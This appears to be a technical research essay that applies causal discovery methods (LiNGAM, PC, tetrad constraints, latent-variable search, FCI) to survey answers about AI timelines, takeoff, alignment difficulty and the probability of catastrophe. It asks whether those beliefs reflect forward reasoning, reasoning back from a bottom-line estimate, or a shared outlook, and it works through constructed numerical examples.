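Predicting K from T leaves residuals of +1 and −1, equally often at both values of T, so the residual is independent of T. Predicting T from K leaves a residual of zero when K is extreme and ±1 when K is average, so the residual is uncorrelated with K but not independent of it. Only T → K fits the assumption of independent errors. If T and the error were both normal, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data would contain no information about which came first.

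Answers about AI risk are not normally distributed. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was more than three times the median, because a minority gave high answers. LiNGAM could use this skew to infer the direction of causation between beliefs, but only if the beliefs themselves are skewed, not just the reported answers.

Much of the skew may come from the percentage scale. Suppose beliefs are normally distributed on the logit scale, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone one standard deviation below the median answers 1%, and someone one standard deviation above answers 19%. The first answer is 4 points below the median and the second is 14 points above it, so the answers are skewed even though the beliefs are symmetric on the logit scale.

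This can create an arrow even when the beliefs themselves give no evidence of direction, as when K and the logit of D are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the survey records K on a symmetric scale and D as a percentage. A sum of independent influences is closer to normal than its most skewed component, so a skewed D causing a nearly normal K fits LiNGAM's assumptions better than the reverse. LiNGAM will therefore tend to report D → K, which is bottom-line inference, because of how the questionnaire asked about D. If the survey recorded K as a skewed percentage and the analyst converted D to logits, LiNGAM would tend to report K → D instead.

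Replacing answers with ranks does not work for LiNGAM, though it is a sensible precaution for partial correlation. Ranking gives every question the same flat distribution, which removes the information LiNGAM needs. An analyst can instead run LiNGAM on both percentages and logits and distrust any arrow that differs between the two runs.

Skew that remains on the logit scale could reflect people's opinions, such as those of a distinct minority who are very worried, but it could also come from rounding and from the number the analyst substitutes for 0%. Analysts can find out by asking about one belief in two formats. AI Impacts did this for timelines, and respondents put human-level AI twice as far away in one format as in the other. With a format effect that large, it would be rash to assume that beliefs have the same distribution as the answers.

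### How often these methods recover a known graph

In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on simulated data from 1,200 known causal graphs. Of these, 1,000 were artificial, 100 described everyday operations such as hospital care or public transport, and 100 used scientific formulas. Each method received 1,000 rows of data per graph. The table gives two scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a method draws most of the true arrows and few false ones. The structural Hamming distance is roughly the number of edges someone would have to add, remove or reverse to reach the true graph, so lower is better.

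| Method (F1 / distance) | Artificial | Operations | Scientific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC | 0.31 / 115 | 0.33 / 34 | 0.22 / 31 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 / 110 | 0.20 / 39 | 0.24 / 35 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 / 81 | 0.63 / 27 | 0.52 / 33 |
| Control using a random order of variables | 0.28 / 218 | 0.25 / 93 | 0.20 / 108 |

PC's F1 is barely above the random control's, but F1 is a poor measure for PC because it counts directed edges and PC deliberately leaves some undirected. PC's distance from the true graph is far better than the control's, but in the scientific graphs it may be no better than an empty graph's. An empty graph's distance equals the number of true arrows, which was between 18 and 50 in those graphs, and PC's distance was 31. LiNGAM did relatively well where effects were linear and additive, as its theory predicts, but its F1 was below the control's in two of the three groups.

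FoundCause is a neural network trained in advance on many simulated graphs. It had the highest F1 in all three groups, but its F1 fell to 0.21 on 13 real datasets with published graphs. The best method on those datasets, another pretrained model, reached only 0.39. Li and colleagues warn that pretrained models may do well on simulations that resemble their training data. They also note that nobody has independently verified the published graphs.

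Four beliefs should be an easier problem than the artificial graphs, which had 10 to 100 variables, because nearly every method did worse as the number of variables grew. But the surveys that cover several of the four beliefs have only 59 to about 180 usable respondents, and in a separate test with 30 variables, most of the improvement came as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

### Checks that need no known answer

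Nobody has a true graph of AI researchers' beliefs to compare results with, but Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a check that uses only what PC has already computed. Their coherency score is the share of PC's test results that agree with the independences its final graph implies. In the 59-person run where the test missed the T–D correlation, PC ran ten tests. If the other nine results were correct, the software could output T → K → D ← A, which implies that T and D are dependent, or T → K ← D ← A, which implies that K and A are dependent. Either graph contradicts one of the ten test results, so the score is 0.9. Any score below 1 means that a test erred or an assumption failed.

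The score can reveal errors even when the graph has no conflicting arrows. On a standard dataset of car specifications, PC produced a graph without such conflicts, but the score was 0.917. Faltenbacher and colleagues also suggest computing the score on increasingly large subsets of the data. In their simulations, it approached 1 when the assumptions held and levelled off below 1 under several kinds of hidden confounding. With only 59 respondents, such a trend would be hard to see.

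Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, compare graphs that the same algorithm learns from different subsets of the variables. In the 59-person example, running PC on T, K and D alone gives T → K ← D, while running it on K, D and A gives K → D ← A. The two graphs disagree about the direction between K and D, so at least one is wrong. Faller and colleagues tested this approach on 100 simulated datasets, using an extension of LiNGAM that allows hidden confounders. The more the subset graphs disagreed, the further the full graph tended to be from the truth (a partial correlation of 0.52, controlling for how densely connected the true graph was). When they used disagreement to choose between two settings of the algorithm, their choice was at least as good as the other in 72% of cases.

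Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because even a useless algorithm can pass every time. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by a simple statistic and connects all of them in that order. The order never changes, so the subset graphs always agree.

Two of the failures that matter most for AI beliefs would also pass. The first occurs when a small sample makes bottom-line inference look like forward inference. All the test results are then consistent with the three arrows into D, and so is every graph built from three of the four beliefs. The second is a shared disposition, which passes if there are enough respondents. Every pair of answers stays dependent whatever the analyst controls for, so PC keeps all six edges among the four beliefs and all three among any three of them. The coherency score is 1 and no two graphs conflict, although no belief in that population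 influences any other.

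## Telling a shared disposition from inference between beliefs

PC produces the same graph for a shared disposition as for respondents who link every belief directly to every other, because it uses only whether each partial correlation is zero. The sign and size of the partial correlations can help tell the two apart, especially the correlation between two premises of catastrophe, such as timelines (T) and alignment difficulty (A), controlling for the probability of catastrophe (D).

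### What each explanation predicts

The figures in this section describe constructed populations, not survey results. Every answer has a variance of 1.

- Under a shared disposition, an unmeasured outlook S has a correlation of 0.7 with each answer, called the answer's loading. Nothing else connects the answers.
- Under bottom-line inference, D causes T, takeoff (K) and A, with a correlation of 0.7 along each arrow.
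- Under forward inference, D equals 0.5T + 0.5K + 0.5A plus an independent remainder, and the three premises are independent of one another.
- The last column of the table is forward inference again, except that T and A already correlate at 0.3, perhaps because one outlook affects both.

| | Shared disposition | Bottom-line inference | Forward, independent premises | Forward, T and A correlated |
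| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and A, no controls | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.30 |
| T and A given K | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.30 |
| T and A given D | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| T and A given D and K | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| T and D, no controls | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| T and D given K and A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Edges PC keeps | all six | T–D, K–D, A–D | T–D, K–D, A–D | the same three and T–A |
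| Directions PC finds | none | none | all three into D | the three into D |

The first two rows are the same for a shared disposition and for bottom-line inference. If a survey didn't ask about D, no analysis could distinguish the two explanations, because D would be an unmeasured cause of the other answers, just as a shared disposition is.

In the first column, controlling for other answers weakens the correlations but never removes them. van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that this holds for any number of answers with a single common cause and linear effects. With loadings of 0.7, their formula is

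0.49 × (1 − c) / (1 − 0.49c),

where c is the share of the variation in S that the controlled answers account for. One answer accounts for 0.49 of it and two account for 0.66, which gives the 0.33 and 0.25 in the table. The result would be zero only if c were 1, and that would take an answer that correlates perfectly with S.

Adding questions raises c, but Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, explain that the partial correlations vanish only when the number of questions grows without limit. With nine questions, the length of Heninger's list, each pair would still have a partial correlation of 0.11 given the other seven. Detecting that reliably takes about 650 respondents. In a smaller survey, PC would delete many of the edges by mistake, and the few that remained would look like direct influences between beliefs.

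### Controlling for the probability of catastrophe

Among respondents who give the same p(doom), a shared disposition would make those with the shortest timelines tend to think alignment is hard too, because their timelines reflect some pessimism that their p(doom) does not. Under bottom-line inference, their timelines would carry no further information about their views on alignment. Under forward inference, they would tend to think alignment is easier than the rest of the group does, since otherwise their p(doom) would be higher. The partial correlation between short timelines and perceived alignment difficulty, controlling for p(doom), is therefore positive under a shared disposition, zero under bottom-line inference and negative under forward inference. No other comparison in the table separates the three explanations as sharply.

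A negative partial correlation is the most informative result. Under a shared disposition with linear effects, partial correlations keep the sign of the ordinary ones, as van Bork and colleagues show. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming linearity. They assume only that each answer tends to rise with S and that the answers are independent given S. To use their result, the analyst should sort respondents into bands of similar D and correlate T with A within each band, because fitting a straight line to a curved relation can itself produce a negative partial correlation.

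A zero or positive partial correlation between T and A given D doesn't rule out forward inference, because the premises may influence D too weakly to outweigh their own correlation. If T and A correlate at r and each influences D with a coefficient of b, the partial correlation is negative only when r is less than [b(1 + r)]². With b = 0.5, it is negative at every possible r. With b = 0.4, r has to be below 0.25, and with b = 0.3, below 0.11. If everyone in a population reasons forward with b = 0.3 and r = 0.3, the partial correlation is +0.17, which looks like a shared disposition.

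The analyst should therefore choose two premises that have as little reason as possible to correlate. T and A are a better choice than T and K, which Kokotajlo expects to correlate through the amount of training AGI needs.

They are also easier to study with existing data. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.33 in either direction takes about 72 respondents, and detecting one of −0.21 takes about 174. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 179 people answered questions on T, K and D. But if AI Impacts assigned the alignment question independently of the timelines question, between 80 and 830 people answered questions on T, A and D. The alignment question is a weak measure of A, but someone could already run this test with it.

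The table contains a second sign of forward inference. Controlling for K and A raises the correlation between T and D from 0.50 to 0.71, because it removes the variation in D that the other two premises cause. If a single common cause explained all the answers, controlling for other answers would always lower the correlation. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* uses contrasts of this kind to test a single-factor model against a sparse network of direct influences, comparing how well each accounts for the same data. The test has to compare two specific models, because if the analyst allows any number of factors and any pattern of links, each kind of model can reproduce whatever the other produces.

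### Tetrad constraints

In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, intelligence, explained why pupils who did well in Classics also did well in French, English and mathematics. A correlation between every pair of subjects, like the one Heninger proposes to look for among AI beliefs, was not enough to show this. A single factor also makes certain products of correlations equal:

r(T,K) × r(A,D) = r(T,A) × r(K,D) = r(T,D) × r(K,A).

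These equalities are called tetrad constraints. They hold because each correlation is the product of two loadings, so each of the three products of correlations contains all four loadings once. They hold even if the loadings differ.

| Constructed population | r(T,K) × r(A,D) | r(T,A) × r(K,D) | r(T,D) × r(K,A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One disposition, loadings 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Two dispositions, one behind T and K, one behind A and D | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
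| T → K → D ← A, with 0.5 along each arrow | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom-line inference | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Forward inference from independent premises | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row resembles Heninger's example of someone who sorts the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", except that here the two dispositions correlate at 0.5. All six correlations are positive, but the tetrads show that one factor is not enough to explain them. Tetrads can't detect a second disposition in every case, though. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) notes that all three products are also equal when one unmeasured variable causes three of the answers and a different one causes the fourth. For example, a gloomy view of technology could drive T, K and A while a separate pessimism about institutions drove D, and the three products would still be equal.

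The last row passes only because each product contains a zero. An analyst would notice that the premises don't correlate at all and would not conclude that they share a cause.

Bottom-line inference is the harder case because it also passes the tetrad test, with D itself as the common factor and a loading of exactly 1. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) proves that if all three products are equal and none of the six correlations is zero, some variable in the causal graph makes the four answers independent of one another once it is controlled for. That variable may be one of the measured beliefs, so after a successful tetrad test the analyst has to control for each belief in turn. If the other three become independent given D, the data fit bottom-line inference. If the other three become independent given K, takeoff is the central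 belief instead. If controlling for any single belief never makes the other three independent, the common cause is something the survey did not record.

The tetrad test also assumes that the common cause has linear effects. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, simulated four answers with a single common cause that had a curved effect on two of them. With 1,000 respondents, the classical test, set to wrongly reject a single cause in 5% of samples, rejected it in 16% when the curve was slight and in over 99% when it was stronger.

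This could easily happen with AI beliefs, because AI Impacts recorded both K and D as percentages. Converting both answers to logits would help. Ying and colleagues also offer a test that allows for curved effects. Its most flexible version wrongly rejected the single cause in fewer than 1% of samples. With 500 respondents, though, that version detected a weak direct influence between two answers in 45% of samples, compared with 73% for the classical test.

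They applied the tests to the views of 3,997 Canadians on false benefit claims, fare dodging, tax evasion and bribery. No test rejected the hypothesis that a single factor underlies all four views, and they interpreted that factor as honesty. They acknowledge that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for there to be a single common cause. People who settled their view of tax evasion first and based the other three on it could have produced the same result, particularly if their answers on tax were a little noisy.

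### When the answer on catastrophe is noisy

Bottom-line inference makes T and A independent given what a respondent really believes about catastrophe. The survey records only the number she writes down, which also depends on rounding, how she read the question and her mood that day. The reliability of an answer is the share of its variance due to real differences in belief rather than random error of this sort.

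Suppose the reliability of D is 0.7. The correlation between T and the recorded D falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × √0.7 = 0.59, while T and A still correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded D then leaves

(0.49 − 0.59²) / (1 − 0.59²) = 0.22.

The partial correlations given D are no longer zero, so PC would keep all six edges if the sample were large enough. A shared disposition would produce exactly these correlations if D loaded on it at 0.84 and the other answers at 0.7. No statistic computed from the correlations can distinguish inference from a shared disposition, because the respondent's actual p(doom) is now an unmeasured common cause, just as a mood would be.

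The other explanations shift too:

| T and A given D | Exact answers on D | D with reliability 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared disposition | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bottom-line inference | 0 | 0.22 |
| Forward inference, independent premises | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Forward inference, T and A correlated at 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.01 |

An analyst who ignored the noise would take bottom-line inference for a shared disposition, and forward inference from correlated premises for bottom-line inference.

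If the reliability is known, the analyst can correct for it with the ratio

r(T,D) × r(A,D) / r(T,A).

With exact answers and linear effects, the ratio is 1 under bottom-line inference, 0.49 under the shared disposition in the table, and 1.41 under forward inference from correlated premises. Noise in D multiplies the ratio by the reliability of D, so dividing by that reliability corrects for it. Random error in T or A cancels out because it lowers the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The ratio becomes unstable when T and A hardly correlate, but then there is little correlation for a shared disposition to explain.

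The conclusion then depends on the estimate of reliability. If the reliability is 0.7, an observed ratio of 0.7 fits bottom-line inference exactly. If it is 0.9, the corrected ratio is 0.78 and a shared disposition fits better. The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers some evidence about reliability, because it asked each participant one question about extremely bad outcomes and one about extinction or disempowerment. The correlation between the two answers would be a rough lower limit on their reliability, because the questions describe different outcomes. It could still be too high if respondents repeated their first answer from memory. Even if the reliability were known to be exactly 0.7, an analyst would need about 245 respondents to distinguish the value expected under a shared disposition (0.39) from the value expected under bottom-line inference (0.22).

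### Mixtures

So far everyone in each population has reasoned in the same way. Suppose instead that half of respondents answer from a shared disposition with loadings of 0.7, and the other half reason forward from independent premises with coefficients of 0.5. If the averages and spreads are the same in both halves, each correlation in the whole sample is the average of the two. T and A correlate at 0.245, and each correlates with D at 0.495. The partial correlation given D is

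(0.245 − 0.495²) / (1 − 0.495²) = 0.00.

The same is true of the other two pairs of premises, and the three tetrad products are equal. Every test described above would indicate bottom-line inference, even though nobody in this population uses it.

The positive relation in one half has cancelled the negative relation in the other. Splitting the sample would reveal this, but the analyst needs to know where to split. Workplace or field might be a rough guide, or the survey could ask respondents how they arrived at their p(doom), if they can say. Without a split, the one remaining sign is that, given D, people with unusually short or long timelines also tend to have unusual views on alignment, in either direction. But the correlation between the squared residuals would be only about 0.11, so detecting it would take about 650 respondents.

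The explanations can also combine in one person, who may derive her p(doom) carefully from her premises and still let her general outlook influence every answer. Suppose an outlook makes T and A correlate at 0.3, and D depends on T, on A and directly on the outlook, with a coefficient of 0.3 for each. The partial correlation of T and A given D is −0.01, so this case would also look like bottom-line inference.

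Epskamp and Fried describe a model for such cases, the residual network, which accounts for one or more common causes and then estimates direct links among what is left. It can't be fitted here because four answers give only six correlations, while the model has seven unknowns (four loadings and three links from the premises to D). Asking more questions about each belief would solve this.

### Searching for latent variables

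Unmeasured causes are also called latent variables. With several questions per belief, the analyst can treat T, K, A and D themselves as latent, and each question as an imperfect measure of one of them. Silva and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds such groupings from the correlations alone:

1. Link every pair of questions, then remove the link between two that are uncorrelated, or uncorrelated given one other question.
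2. Use tetrads to find pairs that can't have the same latent cause, and remove their links.
3. Treat each set of questions that all remain linked to one another as measures of one latent variable.
4. Drop questions that seem to measure two latent variables or to influence one another, and then drop any latent variable with fewer than three questions left.

The second step explains why the method needs so many questions. Suppose three questions measure a latent belief about timelines and three measure one about alignment, with all loadings at 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two beliefs. The three timelines questions and any one alignment question satisfy all the tetrad constraints, so those four alone look like measures of a single belief. The same is true of the three alignment questions and any one timelines question. But with two questions of each kind, the products of correlations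 in the tetrad constraints are 0.24, 0.06 and 0.06. One latent variable behind all six questions would have made those products equal, so there must be at least two. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) makes the more general point that finding sets that fit one factor is of limited use unless the analyst can also show that some latent variables do not cause some of the answers.

The algorithm therefore needs at least twelve questions for four beliefs, three for each, plus spares to replace any it drops. Heninger's list has nine, and only two of them, timelines and takeoff, clearly belong under "AGI is simple", so the algorithm could not recover that group as a latent variable. If the analyst already knows which questions measure which belief, two per belief are enough to test conditional independence among the beliefs.

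In return, most of the random error drops out, so the analyst can estimate the correlations among the beliefs themselves. Bottom-line inference again predicts a partial correlation of zero between T and A given D. A shared disposition could appear in two ways. If it acts directly on every answer and respondents have no separate beliefs behind their answers, all twelve questions form one group, which would strongly support Heninger. If it shapes four distinct beliefs, the algorithm finds four groups, and those beliefs stay correlated no matter what the analyst controls for.

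Silva and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from latent variables with known causes. With 200 respondents and some flawed questions in each group, it assigned 1% to 6% of all the questions to a wrong latent variable, compared with 85% to 92% for standard factor analysis. Working out how the latent variables influence one another was harder. With four latent variables and five questions for each, three in ten samples of 200 respondents produced no false links, compared with eight in ten samples of 10,000.

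They also analysed 127 students' answers to a real questionnaire on stress, depression and religious coping. Its designer had assigned 61 questions to the three topics, and a model with all 61 fitted badly. The algorithm kept 12 questions, grouped them by topic as the designer had, and produced a model that fitted well (p = 0.28). This is encouraging for a survey of AI researchers, since the available samples on AI beliefs are at least as large. But it also suggests that most of the questions in such a survey might be unusable.

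Newer methods still need several questions per belief. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) replaces the series of tetrad tests with a score for each model, which makes the search less dependent on any single test. It still assumes that every question measures exactly one latent variable and that each latent variable has at least three questions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains why some such restriction is unavoidable. Without one, the analyst can redefine the factors so that different loadings become zero, which changes the graph.

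The method of Silva and colleagues also assumes that no recorded answer influences a latent variable. This is usually safe for a questionnaire about stress, because ticking a box doesn't make a student more stressed, but it is less safe for p(doom). A respondent who has never estimated the probability of catastrophe may write 20%, then settle her views on timelines and alignment to fit that number. This is bottom-line inference from a recorded answer, and it violates the assumption.

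## Hidden confounders and what can be learned despite them

Suppose PC draws arrows from timelines (T) and alignment difficulty (A) into the probability of catastrophe (D). A defender of forward inference would be arguing in a circle if they cited those arrows against someone who thinks a shared disposition produced the answers. PC assumes that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured beliefs, which already rules out such a disposition.

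PC can make this mistake even with unlimited data. In a hypothetical population, a hidden sense of how quickly technology changes influences T and D, a separate hidden distrust of institutions influences A and D, and no belief influences any other. If each hidden variable correlates at 0.7 with T or A and at 0.6 with D, then D correlates at 0.42 with both T and A. T and A are independent, but have a partial correlation of −0.21 given D. PC therefore treats D as a collider and outputs T → D ← A, which is forward inference, although both arrows are false.

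The edges that PC leaves out are more trustworthy than its arrows. If T and A really are independent, no hidden variable influences both, unless its effects happen to cancel. A missing edge can therefore count against a disposition behind all four answers, even though an arrow can't. (As before, the worked numbers are made up except where the text names a survey.)

### Candidates for the hidden cause

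Professional community is the easiest candidate confounder to check, because surveys often record it. In Field's survey, safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated averaged 1.57 out of 5, and academics' averaged 3.27. For the statement that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, the averages were 1.29 and 2.93. The gaps are about 1.4 and 1.2 times the standard deviation of all answers to each statement.

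Gaps of this size can create a correlation between two questions that have nothing to do with each other inside either group. Take two equally large groups whose averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart on both questions, where the standard deviation within each group is 1. Each group's average is 0.75 from the overall average, which adds 0.75² = 0.56 to the variance of each question and the same amount to their covariance. The correlation in the pooled sample is

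0.56 / (1 + 0.56) = 0.36.

With four such questions, every pair would correlate at 0.36 and would still have a partial correlation of 0.21 after controlling for the other two. PC would keep all six edges if the sample were large enough.

Only about 9% of respondents in Field's survey were safety researchers, but the differences between the groups' averages would alone produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two statements. Field drew an edge in the network at 0.25. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. An analyst should recompute the correlations without the safety researchers.

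Subtracting each group's average from its members' answers removes the effect of pooling, but is the right correction only if the community shaped the beliefs. Some people become safety researchers because they already expect catastrophe. Suppose T and A are independent, each correlates with D at 0.5, D correlates with working in safety at 0.6, and T and A are linked to working in safety only through D. Controlling for workplace would lower the correlation between T and D from 0.50 to 0.42 and create a correlation of −0.10 between T and A. Nobody can tell from a one-time survey whether the community shaped the beliefs or the beliefs drew people to the community, so it makes sense to report the results with and without the correction.

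Another possible confounder is what people have read. Of Field's respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading could make someone more worried about several things at once, though what people read overlaps heavily with the community they belong to.

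General pessimism would affect answers about many subjects besides AI, and a personality questionnaire might measure some of it. One commenter on a forecasting tournament, discussed below, proposed testing whether the participants most concerned about AI scored higher on neuroticism.

Response habits can make answers correlate even when the beliefs behind them are unrelated. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In Field's survey, this habit would raise agreement with both "overstated" and "turn off". But it should also raise agreement with the statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern. Field found that this statement hardly correlated with the others, so the habit was probably weak in this survey.

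People also differ in how they use percentages. For a remote possibility, one person may write 5% and another 0.01%. If they do this on every question, their answers to different questions will correlate. In a study by the tournament's organisers, members of the public gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. If everyone answers in the same format, the format can't create a correlation by itself, but one can still arise from differences in how people turn a vague impression into a percentage.

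### Using answers about other risks

If a general outlook influences beliefs about AI, it should also affect answers about pandemics and nuclear war. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such answers from 169 forecasters between June and October 2022. Roughly half were experts on some global risk, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes predictions about risk as highly correlated across topics but gives no coefficients. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

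Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, again in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. Discussion could make teammates' forecasts more alike on every risk, so the first-stage forecasts are best for studying an outlook participants already had. This may matter little in practice, because few participants changed their minds.

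Pooling the two groups matters more, because superforecasters gave considerably lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction than experts did. This difference alone would produce some correlation across risks, as in Field's survey. The groups also differed in their exposure to effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a common topic: 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An analyst would need to check whether the correlation holds within each group.

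Karger suggests that the correlation may come from beliefs about how fragile the world is, or about how well regulators respond to threats. Statistically, these beliefs would be hidden causes, but they are also reasonable grounds for a high estimate of several risks. He also gives evidence against a simple tendency of experts to worry about everything. The two groups gave nearly identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. But forecasters can largely base that estimate on the historical record, so their general outlook has little room to affect it.

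The same problem affects the comparison with short-run forecasts. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They think people may look for confirming evidence more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. If so, a general outlook could still shape people's views on takeoff and alignment even when they agree about next year's AI benchmarks.

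Such an outlook may affect timelines less. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Karger reports that one side put the risk at 25% and the other at 0.1%, yet both gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. This is evidence against an outlook that affects T as strongly as D, but it is limited, because two people can agree about 2100 while one expects AI in 2030 and the other in 2090.

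#### Adjusting for the outlook

The simplest adjustment is to control for an answer about another risk, though this removes only part of the effect of a general outlook. Suppose the outlook correlates at 0.5 with T and A, and at 0.7 with answers about nuclear risk (N) and biological risk (B), and that nothing else connects the answers.

| Controls | Correlation of T and A |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.25 |
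| N | 0.15 |
| N and B | 0.10 |
| the outlook itself | 0 |

An analyst with a very large sample would see the remaining 0.10 and might conclude that one AI belief influences the other.

With two such questions, the analyst can do better by estimating how much correlation the outlook should produce:

r(T,N) × r(A,B) / r(N,B) = 0.35 × 0.35 / 0.49 = 0.25.

As in the tetrad constraints, the loadings of N and B cancel. The observed correlation between T and A is also 0.25, so the outlook explains all of it. If the observed value were 0.45, something else would have to account for the other 0.20.

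The calculation fails if N and B have a connection of their own. Suppose distrust of governments raises both and lifts their correlation to 0.6, without affecting T or A. The formula then gives 0.20, and the analyst would wrongly attribute 0.05 to a link between AI beliefs. These risks may also be directly connected to AI. Karger mentions that AI could increase biological risk, and that a major war could accelerate investment in AI. If a respondent raises her estimate of biological risk because she expects an AI catastrophe, her answer on B is an effect of D. Controlling for B would then partly condition on a collider between T and A.

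Questions about asteroids would avoid these connections, but we would learn little from them about anyone's outlook. The best questions would be about risks that have no link to AI but still require a lot of judgement, and these are hard to find. Even these would not help with an outlook that is specific to AI, like Korzekwa's attractor view. That outlook could influence T, K, A and D but not N or B, in which case the adjustment would do nothing.

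The tournament is too small to support much of this analysis. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risks, but the timeline questions were among 45 shorter-run questions, and each participant received a random subset of those. Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the Institute, that only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts gave a date for advanced AI. With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant.

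### The FCI algorithm

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops the assumption of no hidden confounders. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines presented it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. The algorithm still relies on faithfulness and on correct test results. The version described here also assumes that people's answers did not affect whether they took part in the survey.

1. Delete edges in the same way as PC. Put a circle at both ends of each edge that remains, to show that its direction is unknown.
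2. Find colliders by the same rule as PC, and put an arrowhead at the collider on each of its two edges.
3. Test the remaining edges again with additional controls. When there are hidden causes, the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either one, so FCI uses the provisional arrowheads to look for candidates further away.
4. Change all the marks back to circles and repeat step 2 with the updated separating sets.
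5. Replace a circle with an arrowhead or a plain end (a tail) wherever only one of them is compatible with the test results.

An arrowhead at Y means that Y does not influence X, directly or through other variables. A tail at X means that X influences Y.

| Edge | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| X → Y | X influences Y; a hidden variable may also influence both |
| X ↔ Y | neither influences the other; a hidden variable influences both |
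| X o→ Y | Y does not influence X; either X influences Y, or a hidden variable influences both, or both are true |
| X o–o Y | the tests leave the relation open |

Unlike in PC's output, the double-headed arrow has a causal meaning here.

Take the graph T → K → D ← A once more, with correct test results. FCI deletes the same three edges as PC and finds the same collider at D. The extra tests in step 3 delete nothing. The result is

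T o–o K o→ D ←o A.

PC would have reported that takeoff beliefs influence D, but FCI reports only that D does not influence takeoff beliefs. The circle remains because the test results would be exactly the same in a population where K does not influence D. In that population, respondents infer timelines from takeoff speed, and a hidden doubt about whether institutions can cope with surprises raises both K and D.

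The arrowheads at D still mean that respondents did not derive their views on takeoff or alignment from a probability of catastrophe. FCI can therefore rule out bottom-line inference in this population without assuming there are no hidden confounders. The missing edge between T and A rules out a disposition behind all four answers. FCI can't establish that forward inference produced D, because separate hidden causes could have connected D to K and to A.

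The circles also depend on each other, because K is not a collider and so its two edges can't both have arrowheads at K. If the analyst learned from another source that respondents infer takeoff from timelines, then the edge between K and D would have to be K → D.

### A pattern that establishes an arrow

Some patterns let FCI draw an arrow from the tests alone. One of them needs a question that Field's survey included, about the preferred pace of AI development (P). Here a higher P means slower development, so that a higher value is still the more worried answer. The pattern has three parts:

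- T and A are independent;
- T and A each correlate with D, whatever the analyst controls for;
- T and A each correlate with P, but are independent of P given D.

D is not in the separating set of T and A, so the edges from T and A have arrowheads at D. D is in the separating set of T and P, so it can't be a collider between them. Since the edge from T already points into D, the edge between D and P must point out of D. FCI therefore draws D → P, which means that the probability of catastrophe influences how fast people want AI to develop.

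The pattern also excludes a hidden cause of both D and P. If a gloomy temperament influenced both, D would be a collider between T and that temperament. Controlling for D would then make T informative about temperament, and so about P. The table compares the earlier shared disposition with an example in which T, A and P each correlate with D at 0.5.

| How D and P are related | T and A | T and P | T and P given D | FCI's edge |
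| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D influences P | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | D → P |
| D influences P, and a hidden variable influences both | 0 | 0.15 | −0.13 | D o–o P |
| Only a hidden variable connects them | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | D ←o P |
| One disposition influences all the answers (loadings 0.7) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | D o–o P |

In the last row the pattern disappears. T and A correlate, every pair stays dependent whatever is controlled for, and FCI leaves circles at both ends of every edge. So if the test results are right, a disposition behind all the answers can't produce the arrow.

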